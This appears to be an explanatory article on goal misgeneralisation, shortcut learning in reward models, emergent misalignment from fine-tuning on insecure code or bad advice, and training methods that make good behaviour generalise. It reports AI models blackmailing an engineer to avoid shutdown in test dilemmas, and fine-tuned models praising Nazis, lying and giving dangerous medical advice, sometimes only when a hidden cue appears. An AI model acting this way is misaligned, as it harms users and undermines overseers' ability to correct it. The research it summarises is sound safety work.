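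It is also hard to say which goal an agent has learned. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

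### Wrong goals and lost skills

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some goal R, or it comes from a "device", a policy that aims at nothing in particular. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p(path | agent) = Σ_R p(path | R) × p(R)

where p(R) is the prior probability of each goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low but the agent explanation fits better than the device explanation. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while one that got lost had a probability of 7%. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals with sensible priors.

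Capability failures and goal failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that estimates how valuable those effects are. Better predictions would reduce capability failures. But if the value estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions make the system more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

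Similarly, some of the robot policies that followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction competently attempted the wrong task.

### Shortcuts in reward models

In CoinRun, the reward was right and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. When developers train language models to give helpful answers, the reward itself may come from a model with a shortcut. No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers train a reward model on pairs of answers of which people or other models preferred one. It learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r by minimising

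−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% in-distribution and 68.1% on the other datasets. Models trained and tested without the images scored only 1.2 points lower in-distribution, so the text alone was almost enough to pick the preferred answer.

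In the POVID dataset, such cues come from how the rejected answers were made. They are good answers with false details inserted, so irrelevant description became a sign of a bad answer. A reward model trained on POVID was right every time in-distribution but only 47.8% of the time on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing. Length was another cue. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but 67.8% of another dataset's, so a length rule learned from one would usually be wrong on the other. Balancing the lengths in the test data lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so they must have used other cues too.

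The correction trains a text-only model alongside the main one and uses it to find examples where the shortcut fails. Each example's loss in the main model gets the weight

L_text / (L_main + L_text)

where L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that example. If the main model's loss is 0.6, the weight is 0.25 when the text-only loss is 0.2 and 0.75 when it is 1.8. Training therefore concentrates on examples that require the image.

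This raised average OOD accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered ID accuracy from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped when reward models picked the best of 64 answers. On one benchmark, a model scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when an ordinary reward model picked its answers, and 44.5 when a corrected one did. However, the method requires a guess about where the shortcut lies. A text-only model would not pick up a misleading cue in the images.

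### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow dataset can also change a model's behaviour far more broadly than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The models then showed an effect called emergent misalignment, in which they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

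Two control datasets did not produce broad misalignment in the original tests. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on code, even insecure code, is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what supplying the code implies about the assistant.

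The effect occurs across models and with training data other than code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in four model families, including Qwen3.5. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, but matching sets of good advice did not. Using RL to reward wrong answers had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

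Mixing ordinary data into the training set appears to prevent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six small models were trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chats, and only one became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. But Dubiński and colleagues show that misalignment can remain hidden until a prompt resembles the bad training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

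| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with cues from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |

For the mixtures, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In another test, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

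The third row qualifies the original result for the teaching dataset, although GPT-4o showed hardly any effect there (0.3%). In the last row, later training on good chats removed almost all the misalignment even with the cue, which is fairly reassuring. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 good examples were enough on ordinary questions.

Such repairs may be fast partly because of the data used. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a model, and that further bad advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

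### A persona or a neighbourhood

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to a persona, a kind of character that the model learned to represent in pretraining. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. Artificially raising a feature they call "toxic persona" made the original model misaligned, and lowering it made misaligned models behave better. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a general character because that is an easy way to produce the training answers.

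In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue instead that misalignment spreads to prompts close to the training data. They measured how far 822 prompts were from the average training prompt, using the model's internal representation from before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers, and the rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into Python functions, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In one model, training on medical advice and training on insecure code caused internal changes in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a single shared cause.

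Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict its later alignment scores on particular questions. The correlation they report overstates how well one can predict individual answers, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the network layer where it was strongest.

Distance helps predict which prompts will get bad answers, but it does not explain why a model trained on insecure code praises Nazis instead of giving careless answers. A persona would explain that, and the results with cues suggest that a model may adopt one only in certain contexts.

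### Teaching Claude Why

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as readily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research on this at Anthropic, using tests in which an AI agent faces a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

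The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They also built a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so it contained no cases of an AI acting on its own.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
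| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The first two datasets of similar dilemmas show the same choices, but training worked much better when the data explained the reasons for them. The advice dataset matched the results of the largest dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, while training on the similar dilemmas did little to improve behaviour outside the test.

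This is strong evidence that training can produce good test scores while hardly generalising, but weaker evidence that the advice format itself caused the difference. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. When trained without that step, the model still took the harmful action in 19% of cases. The answers to the similar dilemmas were not rewritten this way, so answer quality may explain much of the difference.

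Other training data that differed from the test scenarios also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later RL. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety conversations improved results on the dilemmas.

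Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates such failures, but this is an assessment, not an experimental result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for ten known problems, such as deception. The best fixes their AI agents found also worked on a new benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. However, these tests measured the same failures the fixes had targeted, and preventing those is easier than preventing failures nobody has listed.

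### When behaviour spreads

Whether varied training data help seems to depend partly on whether they allow a model to learn a boundary between situations. Placing coins randomly in CoinRun broke the link between the coin and the end of the level. Adding chats to insecure code breaks no such link, because the bad answers still occur only with code. With this mixture, a model can fit all the examples by learning a new rule, "behave badly when the prompt looks like code". Variety therefore helps if it changes the surroundings while the right behaviour stays the same, as the unused tools did.

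The reasons behind an action also seem to affect how training carries over to new situations. The effects of training on the same insecure code depended on why the user wanted it, and the effects of training on the same good choices depended on whether the AI explained them. An explanation based on honesty or human oversight applies to many situations, whereas a refusal without an explanation is also consistent with a rule about one kind of test.

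The role of similarity is harder to assess, because Li, Dai and colleagues measured distance inside the model, where prompts that look different may be close together. Advice about evading oversight, for example, may be close to an opportunity to evade it. The success of training on the advice data therefore does not necessarily count against the idea that behaviour spreads mainly to nearby prompts, even though the data look unlike the test dilemmas. Measuring how far the advice data and the similar dilemmas each are from the tests, before training, would show whether this distance can predict the spread of good behaviour as well as bad.
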